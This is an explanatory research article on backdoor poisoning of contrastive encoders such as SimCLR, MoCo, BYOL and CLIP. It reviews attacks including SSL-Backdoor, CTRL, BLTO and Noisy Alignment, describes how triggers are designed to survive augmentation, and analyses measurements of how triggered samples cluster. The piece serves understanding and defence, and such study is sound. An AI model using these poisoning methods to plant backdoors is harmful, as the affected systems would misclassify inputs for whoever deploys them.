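# Why backdoored samples cluster in contrastive learning, and how attackers and defenders use it

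## What are contrastive learning and backdoor poisoning?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabeled data. The network, called an encoder, turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a feature vector or embedding. Training adjusts the encoder so that two altered copies of the same photograph get similar vectors and, in most methods, different photographs get dissimilar ones. Developers then build classifiers that take these vectors as input.

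Backdoor poisoning is an attack on the training set. The attacker adds images that contain a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and the trained system works normally except on inputs that contain the trigger. Encoders trained on such data often place triggered images close together in feature space, where each point is a feature vector. Attackers can exploit this clustering, and defenders can search for it.

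### How contrastive learning works

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduces SimCLR, probably the easiest contrastive method to follow. SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two randomly altered copies of each by cropping and resizing a patch, distorting the colors, and adding blur. The alterations are called augmentations, and the 2N resulting images are called views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair. An encoder maps each view to a feature vector h, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps h to another vector z. Training minimizes a number called the loss, which is computed from the z vectors. After training, developers discard the projection head and use h.

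The loss is a form of InfoNCE, a name that comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a view i whose partner is view j, SimCLR computes

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the projected vectors of the two views, and sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The index k runs over every view in the batch except i, so the denominator includes one positive and 2(N − 1) negatives. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Raising a view's similarity to i by 0.5 multiplies its term in the sum by about 148 at τ = 0.1, but only by 1.6 at τ = 1. One can read the fraction as the probability that j, out of all the views k, is i's positive.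 The loss falls as views of the same image move closer together and views of different images move apart.

The choice of augmentations strongly affects what a network learns. Two crops of the same photograph usually share a color distribution, and Chen and colleagues suspect that networks trained with cropping alone match views by color and learn little else. Color distortion prevents this. If a backdoor trigger survives the augmentations, the network can match views by the trigger instead.

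SimCLR ignores class when it forms negative pairs. Two different trucks are a negative pair, just as a truck and a frog are, and so are two different images that carry the same trigger. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the repulsion between triggered images works against the attacker. This repulsion also makes their clustering somewhat puzzling, because SimCLR's loss would seem to push them apart.

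*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) presents MoCo, a method that uses the same kind of loss but takes the negatives from a queue of vectors left over from recent batches, so the number of negatives doesn't depend on the batch size. A second encoder produces the queued vectors. Its weights are a slowly updated moving average of the main encoder's (by default, 99.9% of the old value plus 0.1% of the main encoder's at each step), which keeps older entries comparable with new ones.

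BYOL and SimSiam use no negative pairs, so they risk collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector. All positive pairs then match perfectly, but the encoder is useless. BYOL, from *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* by Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), trains an "online" network to predict what a "target" network outputs for the other view of the same image. The target network is a slow moving average of the online one. SimSiam, from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* by Chen and He (2020), drops the moving average and runs both views through one encoder, but treats the output for one view as a constant when it computes the weight update. SimSiam needs this "stop-gradient" to avoid collapse. A linear classifier on its features reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, but only 0.1%, the level of chance, when the stop-gradient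 was removed.

Grill and colleagues presented BYOL as an alternative to contrastive methods, but backdoor researchers study all four methods as contrastive learning. The difference matters because an explanation of why triggered images cluster cannot apply to BYOL or SimSiam if it depends on negative pairs, which neither method uses.

CLIP replaces the second view with a caption. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. In a batch of N pairs, the N true matches are the positives and the N² − N mismatches are the negatives, which is over a billion negatives at their batch size of 32,768. To classify an image with no further training, a user embeds the class names as text and picks the name whose vector is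 most similar to the image's.

### From poisoned images to a misled classifier

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker can poison 1% of them, or 500 images, and wants the model to classify every image with the trigger as "truck". *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks in this setting.

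*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic attack. The attacker pastes the trigger onto 500 of the 5,000 truck images and no other images. The victim trains an encoder on the whole set, freezes it, and trains a linear classifier on its features using a small, clean labeled set. At test time the classifier sorts ordinary images well, but when the attacker pastes the trigger onto a frog image, it outputs "truck". The classifier's training data contained no trigger, so the backdoor reaches it only through the encoder's features.

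The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. With ten classes, an attack with no effect scores about 10%, and Sun and colleagues measured 9.97% on a SimCLR encoder with no backdoor. The attacker also wants accuracy on clean images to stay high, since a drop would make the victim suspicious. This seems easy to achieve, because in the comparison by Dai and colleagues, clean accuracy ended between 75% and 85% under every attack, and no attack reduced it significantly.

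The attacker in this example only adds data. Saha and colleagues assume an attacker who posts poisoned images on the web, waits for a scraper to collect them, and knows nothing about the encoder's architecture or training settings. They argue that unlabeled datasets are vulnerable to this because checking a billion scraped images by hand takes about as much work as labeling them. The attacker usually does need images of the target class. Early attacks used several hundred, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used only three in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed the need for labels. One of their two methods picks the images to poison by clustering the unlabeled data.

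A stronger attacker trains the encoder and releases it for others to download. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) gives the example of BadEncoder, which modifies a pre-trained encoder so that the features of triggered images align with a class the attacker chooses. This attacker can specify the desired feature positions directly in the loss, whereas one who only adds data must rely on the victim's training to produce them. Evidence about one kind of attacker therefore may not apply to the other.

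With CLIP, an attacker who can change only the training data can alter captions as well as images. Dai and colleagues exclude caption attacks from their comparison because they consider rewriting a caption much like rewriting a label.

### Why the attacker works through geometry

In supervised learning, the training data have labels, so an attacker can add the trigger to a picture of a frog and label it "truck". The loss then directly rewards the model for predicting "truck". Contrastive training uses no labels. Its loss compares feature vectors with one another, and the label "truck" is used only later, when the victim trains the classifier. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) treat this as the main difference between the two settings, because without labels the attack can affect predictions only through the features.

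So the attacker has to get triggered images into the region of feature space that the classifier will later assign to trucks. This region is larger than the area that clean trucks occupy, because a linear classifier divides the whole space among its ten classes. The classifier will label a tight cluster of triggered images "truck" if it lies in this region, even if it is far from any real truck. Mixing with the clean trucks makes success more likely but isn't necessary.

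The main data-poisoning attacks take different routes there:

- SSL-Backdoor, by Saha and colleagues, pastes a small colored patch at a random spot on target-class images.
- CTRL, by Li and colleagues, adds a faint frequency pattern to the color channels of target-class images, which tends to survive cropping.
- CorruptEncoder, by Zhang and colleagues, puts a target-class object and the trigger into one background image, so that two random crops may catch one each.
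- BLTO, by Sun and colleagues, trains a network to generate triggers that hold up against a simulated victim.
- Noisy Alignment, in the account that Dai and colleagues give of it, joins a triggered image of any class to a target-class image in a single composite.

### Compactness and isolation

Compactness is how close the triggered images lie to one another. Isolation is how far the group lies from clean images. Neither settles the other, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in some encoder two clean trucks are 0.6 apart on average, and that a clean truck's nearest clean neighbor is 0.3 away. (If all vectors have length 1, distances run from 0 to 2.) The 500 triggered images could then look like any of these:

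| Triggered group | Average distance between two triggered images | Distance from a triggered image to the nearest clean one |
|---|---|---|
| Compact and isolated | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Compact and merged | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loose and isolated | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Loose and merged | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A compact, merged group is a dense pocket inside the cloud of clean trucks. A loose, merged group is spread throughout that cloud, so its position doesn't distinguish it from the clean trucks. Researchers call this mixing with clean target-class images "entanglement."

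Which groups a defender can find depends on what the defender measures. A common measure of density is the k-distance, the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbor. With k = 50, it is small for both compact groups because each triggered image has 499 others close by, whether or not clean trucks are also nearby. A defender who instead looks for a gap between groups will find the isolated ones but miss the dense pocket.

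Distinguishing compactness from isolation also resolves some apparent contradictions. Dai and colleagues report that triggered images are densely packed regardless of their original class. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images overlap heavily with clean target-class images. One encoder can show both, because poisoned images can be close to one another without being far from clean ones.

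### Where the idea came from

Detecting backdoored samples by the position of their features began in supervised learning. In the supervised version of the example, the attacker labels triggered frogs as trucks. The network must give real trucks and triggered frogs the same output, but it can recognize the trucks by their wheels and the frogs by the trigger. The usual loss depends only on the output, so, as Li and colleagues explain in their 2023 comparison, it doesn't force the two kinds of image to have similar features. Often the features differ enough that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters within the class "truck". The assumption that such separate clusters will form is called latent separability.

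Several detectors rely on this clustering. Activation clustering, as Li and colleagues describe it, collects the features from the network's second-to-last layer and splits each class into two clusters. It then computes a silhouette score, which measures how well the two-way split fits, and treats the class with the best fit as the attacker's target. The smaller cluster in that class is suspect, since the attacker presumably cannot poison more than half of the data. SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) separates each feature vector into a part that reflects its class and a part that reflects ordinary variation, then looks for the class best described as a mixture of two groups.

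Both detectors work class by class, so they need labels, which a contrastive training set doesn't have. Labels alone would not be enough, because the detectors also depend on poisoned images standing apart from clean images of the same class, and a contrastive attack that draws the trigger toward the target class reduces that separation.

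## Do poisoned samples really form a group of their own?

Published measurements of triggered images seem to conflict. Some researchers found a tight cluster far from clean images, some found no cluster, and some found triggered images thoroughly mixed with the target class. Differences in which images each team compared and whether the encoder had learned the trigger explain most of the conflict.

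### Two early results

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. They pasted a small checkerboard patch onto a few hundred varied images and gave them captions describing the target class. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time.

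Measuring that success rate was expensive. Each training run yields one backdoor, so every attempt needs a new model, and tests at three poisoning rates took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. For their further experiments, Carlini and Terzis devised a more stable measure, the backdoor z-score. It compares the similarity of two triggered images with the similarity of two ordinary ones:

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\langle f(u \oplus b), f(v \oplus b)\rangle - \mathrm{mean}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}{\sigma}$$

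Here f is the image encoder, u and v are random images, u ⊕ b is image u with the patch, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. σ is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary images. The printed definition divides by the variance, but the reported scores fit only the standard deviation. Two ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.1, and two images with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, a difference of five standard deviations.

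For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.78 corresponds to a distance of about 0.66, and a similarity of 0.1 to about 1.34. So the triggered images were roughly half the normal distance apart, which makes them a compact group but far from a single point.

The z-score was low whenever the model failed to learn the trigger. With 75 poisoned images, it was 2.5 when the patch was always in the top left corner and close to zero when the patch was placed at random, although random placement worked better with more than 300 poisoned images. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million parameters, the z-score was 5.4 on some runs and 0.3 on others, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

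These failures also serve as a control, because the test images carried the patch in every run. If the patch alone made images look alike to the encoder, the score would have stayed high. Nearly all of the compactness in these CLIP models therefore came from training.

The z-score has no term for the distance to clean images, so it measures compactness, not isolation. Its baseline is also easy to beat, because two random images usually show different things, and Carlini and Terzis found that the chance of two images sharing a class rises exponentially with their similarity. A model that treated every triggered image as an ordinary basketball would therefore get a high z-score, even if it packed the triggered images no more tightly than real basketballs. Samples can also have a high average similarity but sparse immediate neighborhoods, which researchers have found around poisoned samples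 in CLIP.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, reported nearly the opposite for SimCLR. They ran two attacks on CIFAR-10, both designed for supervised learning. BadNets pastes a small square onto images of any class and changes their labels to the target class. The label-consistent attack poisons only images of the target class, and first adds adversarial noise (small changes computed to make a network misread an image).

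After supervised training, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster under both attacks. When Huang and colleagues discarded the labels and trained with SimCLR, the cluster disappeared, and the poisoned images lay near clean images of their true class. The result is a little less clear for the label-consistent attack, because they report in an appendix that its poisoned images were spread over different areas. They suggest that the adversarial noise makes these images resemble other classes to the network.

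Huang and colleagues also froze the SimCLR encoder and trained a classifier on it with the poisoned labels, so every BadNets image still had the target label. Only 5.2% of triggered test images were assigned to the target class. If the triggered images had formed a distinct group in SimCLR's feature space, the classifier could easily have learned to assign that group to the target class. Their full defense, which adds filtering and fine-tuning, lowered the rate to 1.0% with a SimCLR encoder but left it at 100% with a supervised one.

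Huang and colleagues attribute this to SimCLR's strong augmentations, which damage the trigger before the encoder can learn it. That explanation is plausible for a 2 × 2 pixel square, which a random crop can easily remove. BadNets also adds its trigger to images from all ten classes, whereas attacks built for contrastive learning usually tie the trigger to one class.

They also argued that clustering poisoned samples is very difficult under self-supervised training in general. To test this, they optimized a trigger that could alter the whole image, so that an encoder they had already trained would place triggered images close together. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against an undefended supervised model and 1.0% of the time against their defense, which trains a new encoder from scratch. But this trigger was tuned to one finished encoder, so its failure doesn't rule out other triggers.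 BLTO, for example, tunes its trigger against a simulated victim and works on SimCLR.

### What t-SNE plots can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about where poisoned samples lie comes from t-SNE, which plots points with hundreds of coordinates in two dimensions. For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to other points into probabilities of being a neighbor, using a distance scale that is shorter in crowded regions and longer in sparse ones. It then moves the points around the plot until the neighbor probabilities there roughly match the original ones.

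A t-SNE plot is therefore fairly good evidence of which points are neighbors. It is poor evidence of how compact a cluster is, because the adaptive scale spreads out crowded regions. It is also poor evidence of how isolated a cluster is, because the method puts little weight on large distances. An empty band between two clusters suggests that few points in one have neighbors in the other, but the width of the band means little.

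*CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper on defending CLIP against data poisoning, has the clearest picture of triggered images apparently forming a group of their own. It plots random ImageNet images together with triggered copies of the same images, and the copies cluster far from the originals. This supports the claim that the trigger overrides the content of the image. However, the plot can't show whether the copies are also separate from the target class, because only about one in a thousand random ImageNet images belongs to that class.

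Sampling also affects the plots by Huang and colleagues. They drew every poisoned image but only 10% of the clean ones for the supervised models, and 30% of the poisoned images and 10% of the clean ones for SimCLR. Poisoned images are thus overrepresented tenfold in the supervised plots and threefold in the SimCLR plots, which makes the supervised clusters look more solid by comparison. This difference in sampling wouldn't explain why the poisoned images moved to their true classes, though, and the classifier results agree with that move.

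Li and colleagues made fairer t-SNE plots in their 2023 comparison. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with CTRL's frequency trigger, using only target-class images, and trained both supervised and contrastive encoders. The poisoned images were well separated from clean target-class images in the supervised encoder but overlapped heavily with them in the contrastive ones. But t-SNE evens out density, so a dense pocket of poisoned images inside the target class could look much like a loose mixture. Distinguishing the two requires measurements in the original feature space.

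### Mixed with the target class and still tightly packed

Li and colleagues did so with two measurements. One of them, the entanglement ratio, starts from clean images of the target class and counts what lies around them. The authors build a reference set D from n random images of each class plus n poisoned images, which they treat as an extra class. They also draw a separate test set of m clean target-class images, $D^t$. For each test image they find the k nearest neighbors in D and record the share that belongs to each class c. Written as that share, the ratio is

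$$\mathrm{ER}(f,c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in D^t} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(f(x))} \mathbf{1}[\text{class of } x' = c]$$

where $N_k(f(x))$ is the set of k neighbors and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 3 of a clean truck's 10 nearest neighbors are poisoned images, 3 are clean trucks and 4 come from other classes. The truck then contributes 30% for the poisoned class and 30% for the truck class. Because D contains equally many poisoned and clean target-class images, equal ratios mean that a clean target-class image's neighbor is as likely to be poisoned as to be a clean image from the same class.

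Li and colleagues found almost exactly this for MoCo on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbors, and so did clean images of the target class. That leaves about 38% for the other 99 classes, or 0.4% each on average. In supervised encoders, by contrast, the ratio for poisoned images was no higher than for an unrelated class. (The stated sample sizes are n = 800 and m = 1,000. CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so the figure of 31% must come from other sizes or from repeated images.)

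The difference between contrastive and supervised encoders held in other setups. SimCLR encoders with three other network architectures also mixed poisoned and clean target-class images, and a visible patch gave a similar result to the frequency trigger.

A high ratio does not by itself prove that the encoder has learned the trigger. The poisoned images are target-class images with a faint pattern added, so an encoder that ignored the pattern would also mix them with clean target-class images. The supervised encoders did separate such images, but the contrastive result could still partly reflect their shared content. Li and colleagues also cut a SimCLR encoder off at earlier layers and found similar patterns of entanglement. At the earliest cut they tested, the attack success rate was 15.2%, against 86.4% for the full encoder, so entanglement of the poisoned training images is apparently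 not enough to make a backdoor work. The ratio would be a stricter test if the triggered images came from other classes, for example if it measured whether frogs with the trigger had trucks as neighbors when truck was the target class.

Li and colleagues also measured how compact the triggered group is. In a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, they computed the average distance between pairs of triggered images and between pairs of clean images within each class. After normalization, the triggered group had a value of 0.0, while every clean class had at least 0.56. The 0.0 means that the triggered group had the smallest average distance in the comparison, not that its images map to the same point. We also can't calculate from these values how many times tighter the triggered group is, because normalization removes the original zero point.

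Even so, this is stronger evidence of compactness than the z-score because it compares the spacing of triggered images with the spacing of images within a single class. The triggered images lie closer together than the members of any natural class, so the result can't arise merely because the encoder treats them as ordinary members of the target class.

The same kind of encoder on the same dataset showed both tight packing and entanglement. The entanglement ratio couldn't reveal the tight packing because it is calculated from only the neighbors of clean images. A poisoned image could be surrounded almost entirely by other poisoned images and still be among the neighbors of many clean truck images.

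In a roughly round cloud of points in many dimensions, a typical point is only about 0.7 times as far from the center as it is from another typical point. A dense group of triggered images near the center of the truck class would therefore be closer to most trucks than the trucks are to one another. Neither measurement establishes whether the triggered images lie near the center.

Li and colleagues also found some indirect evidence of compactness by changing the task. They trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-100, then used the encoder to classify CIFAR-10, which has different classes. Accuracy was 53.3% on clean images but 18.1% on triggered ones, and most of the triggered images were assigned to the same wrong class. They suspect that the triggered images had stayed together and happened to lie near that class. If the trigger had only scrambled the features, the errors would probably have spread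 over several classes.

### The same measurement across attacks and encoders

The results so far concern a few combinations of trigger and encoder. Dai and colleagues covered many more in their 2026 comparison, using a measure they designed for testing whether someone trained a model on a marked dataset. They take n clean images from classes other than the target, compute their features $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

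$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

They then add the trigger to the same images and recompute the average to get S′. The similarity gap is Δ = S′ − S. A positive gap means the trigger brings images of different classes closer together. Since none of the images belong to the target class, the gap avoids the problem of shared content that complicates the entanglement ratio.

The table shows the gap in encoders trained on poisoned data. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and its images are much larger than those in CIFAR-10. The last column gives the range over 12 control encoders, which Dai and colleagues trained with the same four methods on three other datasets without the trigger.

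| Attack | Poisoned dataset | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.054 | 0.111 | 0.131 | 0.022 to 0.055 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 0.315 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0.202 | 0.000 to 0.011 |
| BLTO | CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.008 to 0.044 |
| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0.558 | 0.378 | −0.030 to 0.103 |
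| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.000 to 0.004 |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.002 to 0.005 |
| BLTO | ImageNet-100 | 0.217 | 0.110 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.012 to 0.119 |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | 0.283 | 0.144 | 0.514 | 0.599 | 0.002 to 0.047 |

The gap varies widely. With the same kind of poisoned images, CTRL produced a gap of 0.315 on SimCLR and 0.007 on MoCo v2, an updated version of MoCo. Its attack success rate was 97.9% on SimCLR and at chance level on MoCo v2.

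On ImageNet-100, CTRL and SSL-Backdoor left almost no gap on any encoder, and both attacks failed. Dai and colleagues attribute this to image size. A fixed-size patch covers much less of a 224 × 224 image than of a 32 × 32 one, and they argue that CTRL's fixed perturbation is similarly diluted. BLTO and Noisy Alignment kept clear gaps on both datasets.

A larger gap doesn't always mean a more successful attack. On SimCLR with CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor had a larger gap than BLTO (0.157 versus 0.125), but BLTO succeeded 90.8% of the time. SSL-Backdoor's success rate never exceeded about 39% on any of the four encoders. Triggered images can cluster in a region that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class, in which case the attack fails.

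The gap allows only rough comparisons between encoders, because it depends on how similar clean images already are. If their average similarity is 0.6, the gap can't exceed 0.4. Like the z-score, the gap compares triggered images with a mixture of clean images from different classes, which is an easy baseline to exceed. It therefore can't show whether triggered images are packed more tightly than images in a natural class.

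BLTO's ImageNet-100 trigger produced a gap of 0.217 in the poisoned SimCLR encoder, but it also produced gaps of 0.119, 0.058 and 0.045 in control SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNette, whose training data did not contain the trigger. If these controls are a fair guide, between about a fifth and just over half of the gap in the poisoned encoder comes from the trigger itself.

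This isn't very surprising, because a pattern that appears in every image gives the images something in common. BLTO also optimizes its trigger to move features toward a chosen target, and some of that movement seems to carry over to other encoders. CTRL's faint pattern had almost no such effect in the controls, so its gap of 0.315 on SimCLR must come almost entirely from training on poisoned data.

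These controls are imperfect because they differ from the poisoned encoders in more than the poison. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 may respond oddly to large ImageNet photographs, with or without a trigger. A better control would be a second encoder trained on ImageNet-100 with the same settings and no poisoned images. Without it, we can't be sure how much of the grouping is due to the trigger itself.

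Results for CTRL's frequency trigger also conflict. Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of 89.1% with MoCo on CIFAR-10, and their figure of 31% entanglement also comes from MoCo. Dai and colleagues found no backdoor with MoCo v2. On ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues measured success rates between 42% and 48%, while Dai and colleagues measured rates of roughly chance. The two teams used different versions of MoCo and trained for different lengths of time, and neither isolated the cause, so it is too early to conclude that MoCo-style training resists this trigger.

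### Which property holds under which conditions

Whether triggered images form a compact group depends on whether the encoder has learned the trigger. They drew together in large CLIP models and under BLTO and Noisy Alignment on all four image encoders. They did not in small CLIP models, under BadNets with SimCLR, or under CTRL and SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100. Huang and colleagues studied triggers that SimCLR largely failed to learn, so the triggered images formed no group. Their results are therefore consistent with the later ones.

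The evidence here for the stronger claim, that triggered images are packed more tightly than a natural class, comes only from the distances that Li and colleagues measured in SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The z-score and the similarity gap are consistent with this claim but can't confirm it, because both use images of different classes as the baseline.

After supervised training, poisoned images often form their own cluster, as they did in plots by Huang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. For contrastive encoders trained on images alone, the evidence favors the view that poisoned images become entangled with the target class, at least when the attacker poisons images of that class. The evidence for entanglement is weaker for triggered images of other classes. A high attack success rate doesn't establish entanglement, since an attack can succeed without it. For CLIP, the plot in *CleanCLIP* is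 good evidence that triggered images move away from their clean originals, but only weak evidence that they are separate from the target class.

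## Why does contrastive training pull triggered samples together?

Poisoned images cluster even under SimCLR and MoCo, which push different images apart. The most likely reason is that the trigger helps the encoder match the two views of each poisoned image, while the repulsion between poisoned images is often too weak to keep them apart. A published theorem also predicts the clustering, but it does little to explain why it happens.

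### The trigger appears in both views

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) gives the usual account, in which a trigger that persists across augmented views becomes a stable cue in feature space. If this is right, a trigger that augmentation usually removes should fail. Li and colleagues tested such a trigger in the paper that introduced CTRL. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and measured these attack success rates:

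| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL's frequency pattern | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| Small patch, random position | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Small patch, always in the lower right corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

The two patch attacks differ only in where the patch goes, yet the corner patch did no better than chance. Random cropping probably explains this. A 23 × 23 crop covers about half of a 32 × 32 image and can sit in 100 positions. All 100 include the whole of a 5 × 5 patch in the center, but only one includes the whole patch if it is in the corner. With a corner patch, the whole trigger therefore rarely appears in one view, let alone in both.

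Survival explains why two views of the same poisoned image match. Different poisoned images end up together because the encoder applies the same computation to every image. Once it responds to the trigger, it adds much the same component to the features of every image that carries it. Li and colleagues describe this with a mixing model:

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-a)\,f(x) + a\,f(r)$$

Here x is a clean image, r is the trigger, and x ⊕ r is the image with the trigger added. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the trigger contributes to the features. The model relies on the encoder keeping content and trigger separable, which Li and colleagues expect to be only approximately true.

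To see what the model implies, take two images u and v whose content features have cosine similarity s. Suppose that all content and trigger features have length 1 and that the trigger's feature is orthogonal to both images' content, meaning that its similarity to them is 0. The inner product of the two mixtures is then (1 − a)²s + a², and each mixture has squared length (1 − a)² + a². Dividing one by the other gives the cosine similarity of the triggered images:

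$$\cos = \frac{(1-a)^2 s + a^2}{(1-a)^2 + a^2}$$

With s = 0.3, the similarity rises to 0.65 at a = 0.5 and to 0.96 at a = 0.8. The model also predicts how similar a triggered image is to a different, clean image:

| Trigger weight a | Two triggered images | A triggered image and a clean one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.07 |

The trigger component has little effect on similarity when it is small, but outweighs differences in content when it is large. In the CLIP encoder, the trigger raised average similarity from 0.1 to 0.78, which would fit the formula if a were about 0.64. Some value of a would fit any such rise, so this doesn't test the model. A test would check whether the trigger moves the features of different images in the same direction.

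In this example the triggered group is both compact and isolated, because the trigger has nothing in common with any clean image. Entanglement requires the trigger's feature to resemble the target class. Li and colleagues argue that training produces this resemblance. For two views of a poisoned truck, with content x and x⁺ and trigger r and r⁺, their model gives

$$(1-a)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + a^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + a(1-a)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

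The goal of training is to make this sum large. The bracketed part grows as the trigger's feature gets closer to the truck's, so they conclude that aligning the two views also entangles the trigger with trucks.

They prove that if positive pairs have a similarity of at least 1 − ε, a triggered image from another class has an expected similarity of at least a − ε/(2(1 − a)) to a clean truck. With a = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.4. The proof assumes that the similarity without the trigger is about zero.

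However, the proof has a gap because it never rescales the mixture to length 1. If the trigger and truck features are orthogonal and a = 0.5, the mixture has length 0.71, and its inner product with an identical copy is only 0.5. Under the proof's assumptions, this value can be near 1 only if the trigger's feature nearly equals the truck's. But cosine similarity ignores length, so the two identical views already have a similarity of 1, and training doesn't have to bring the trigger and truck features together.

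The mixing model is therefore a reasonable explanation for compactness, but the theorem doesn't establish why entanglement occurs. The entanglement that researchers have measured must have a further cause, such as random crops that show the trigger in one view and the target object in the other.

### Easy features can displace content

An encoder could in principle record both the trigger and the full content of an image, but research suggests that feature suppression may prevent this. Feature suppression occurs when two views share several features and the encoder uses only some of them.

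Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built datasets to measure this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. In one, two handwritten digits share a canvas. They kept one digit at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other from that size to 80 × 80. SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to an untrained network's accuracy of about 17%. A supervised network still classified the small digit with 99.0% accuracy.

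In another experiment, closer to a backdoor trigger, they gave each image extra channels that encoded a random number. Augmentation left these channels untouched, so both views carried the same number. A few added bits reduced accuracy sharply, and fewer than 15 made the encoder ignore the CIFAR-10 pictures altogether. Larger batches, different contrastive losses and MoCo's queue didn't prevent this, and a lower temperature helped only slightly. A preliminary test with BYOL, which doesn't use negative pairs, also showed suppression, so such pairs don't seem to be essential to it.

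The task requires little information, which helps explain this result. In a batch of 512 images, each view has 1,023 candidates for its partner, and picking the right one takes about 10 bits. If a random number supplies those bits, the loss does little to train the encoder to recognize what is in the picture.

Every poisoned image carries the same trigger, so the trigger distinguishes poisoned images from clean ones but not from one another. Suppose five of the 512 images are poisoned, or about 1%. An encoder that detects the trigger perfectly can narrow a poisoned view's candidates from 1,023 to nine: its partner and the eight views of the other four poisoned images. That supplies about 6.8 of the 10 bits. For a clean view, the absence of a trigger rules out only ten candidates, which supplies about 0.01 bits.

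The trigger is therefore very useful for matching poisoned images and almost useless for matching clean ones. It should displace content mainly in the features of triggered images, which fits the finding that clean accuracy barely changes under attack. Some content should survive even in the features of poisoned images, because the encoder needs it to choose among the last nine candidates.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, analyzed InfoNCE with unlimited negatives and features spread evenly over their possible values. They proved that, for any given feature, some encoders reach the lowest possible loss while distinguishing its values, and others reach it while ignoring the feature. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine which features an encoder will use, and suppression isn't simply a result of training too briefly.

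What an encoder learns also depends on how hard the images are to tell apart. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that varied in color, shape and texture. Color was easier to predict from encoders with a lower loss, but shape and texture were harder to predict. Color was an easy feature because a classifier could already read it from an untrained encoder. High temperatures favored color, while low temperatures favored shape and texture.

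If a trigger behaves like color, lowering the temperature should make the encoder rely on it less. Training on the same poisoned data at several temperatures would test this prediction.

Robinson and colleagues also proved that when a positive pair and all its negatives share a feature, any encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses that feature. A trigger therefore helps the encoder match views only because most images lack it.

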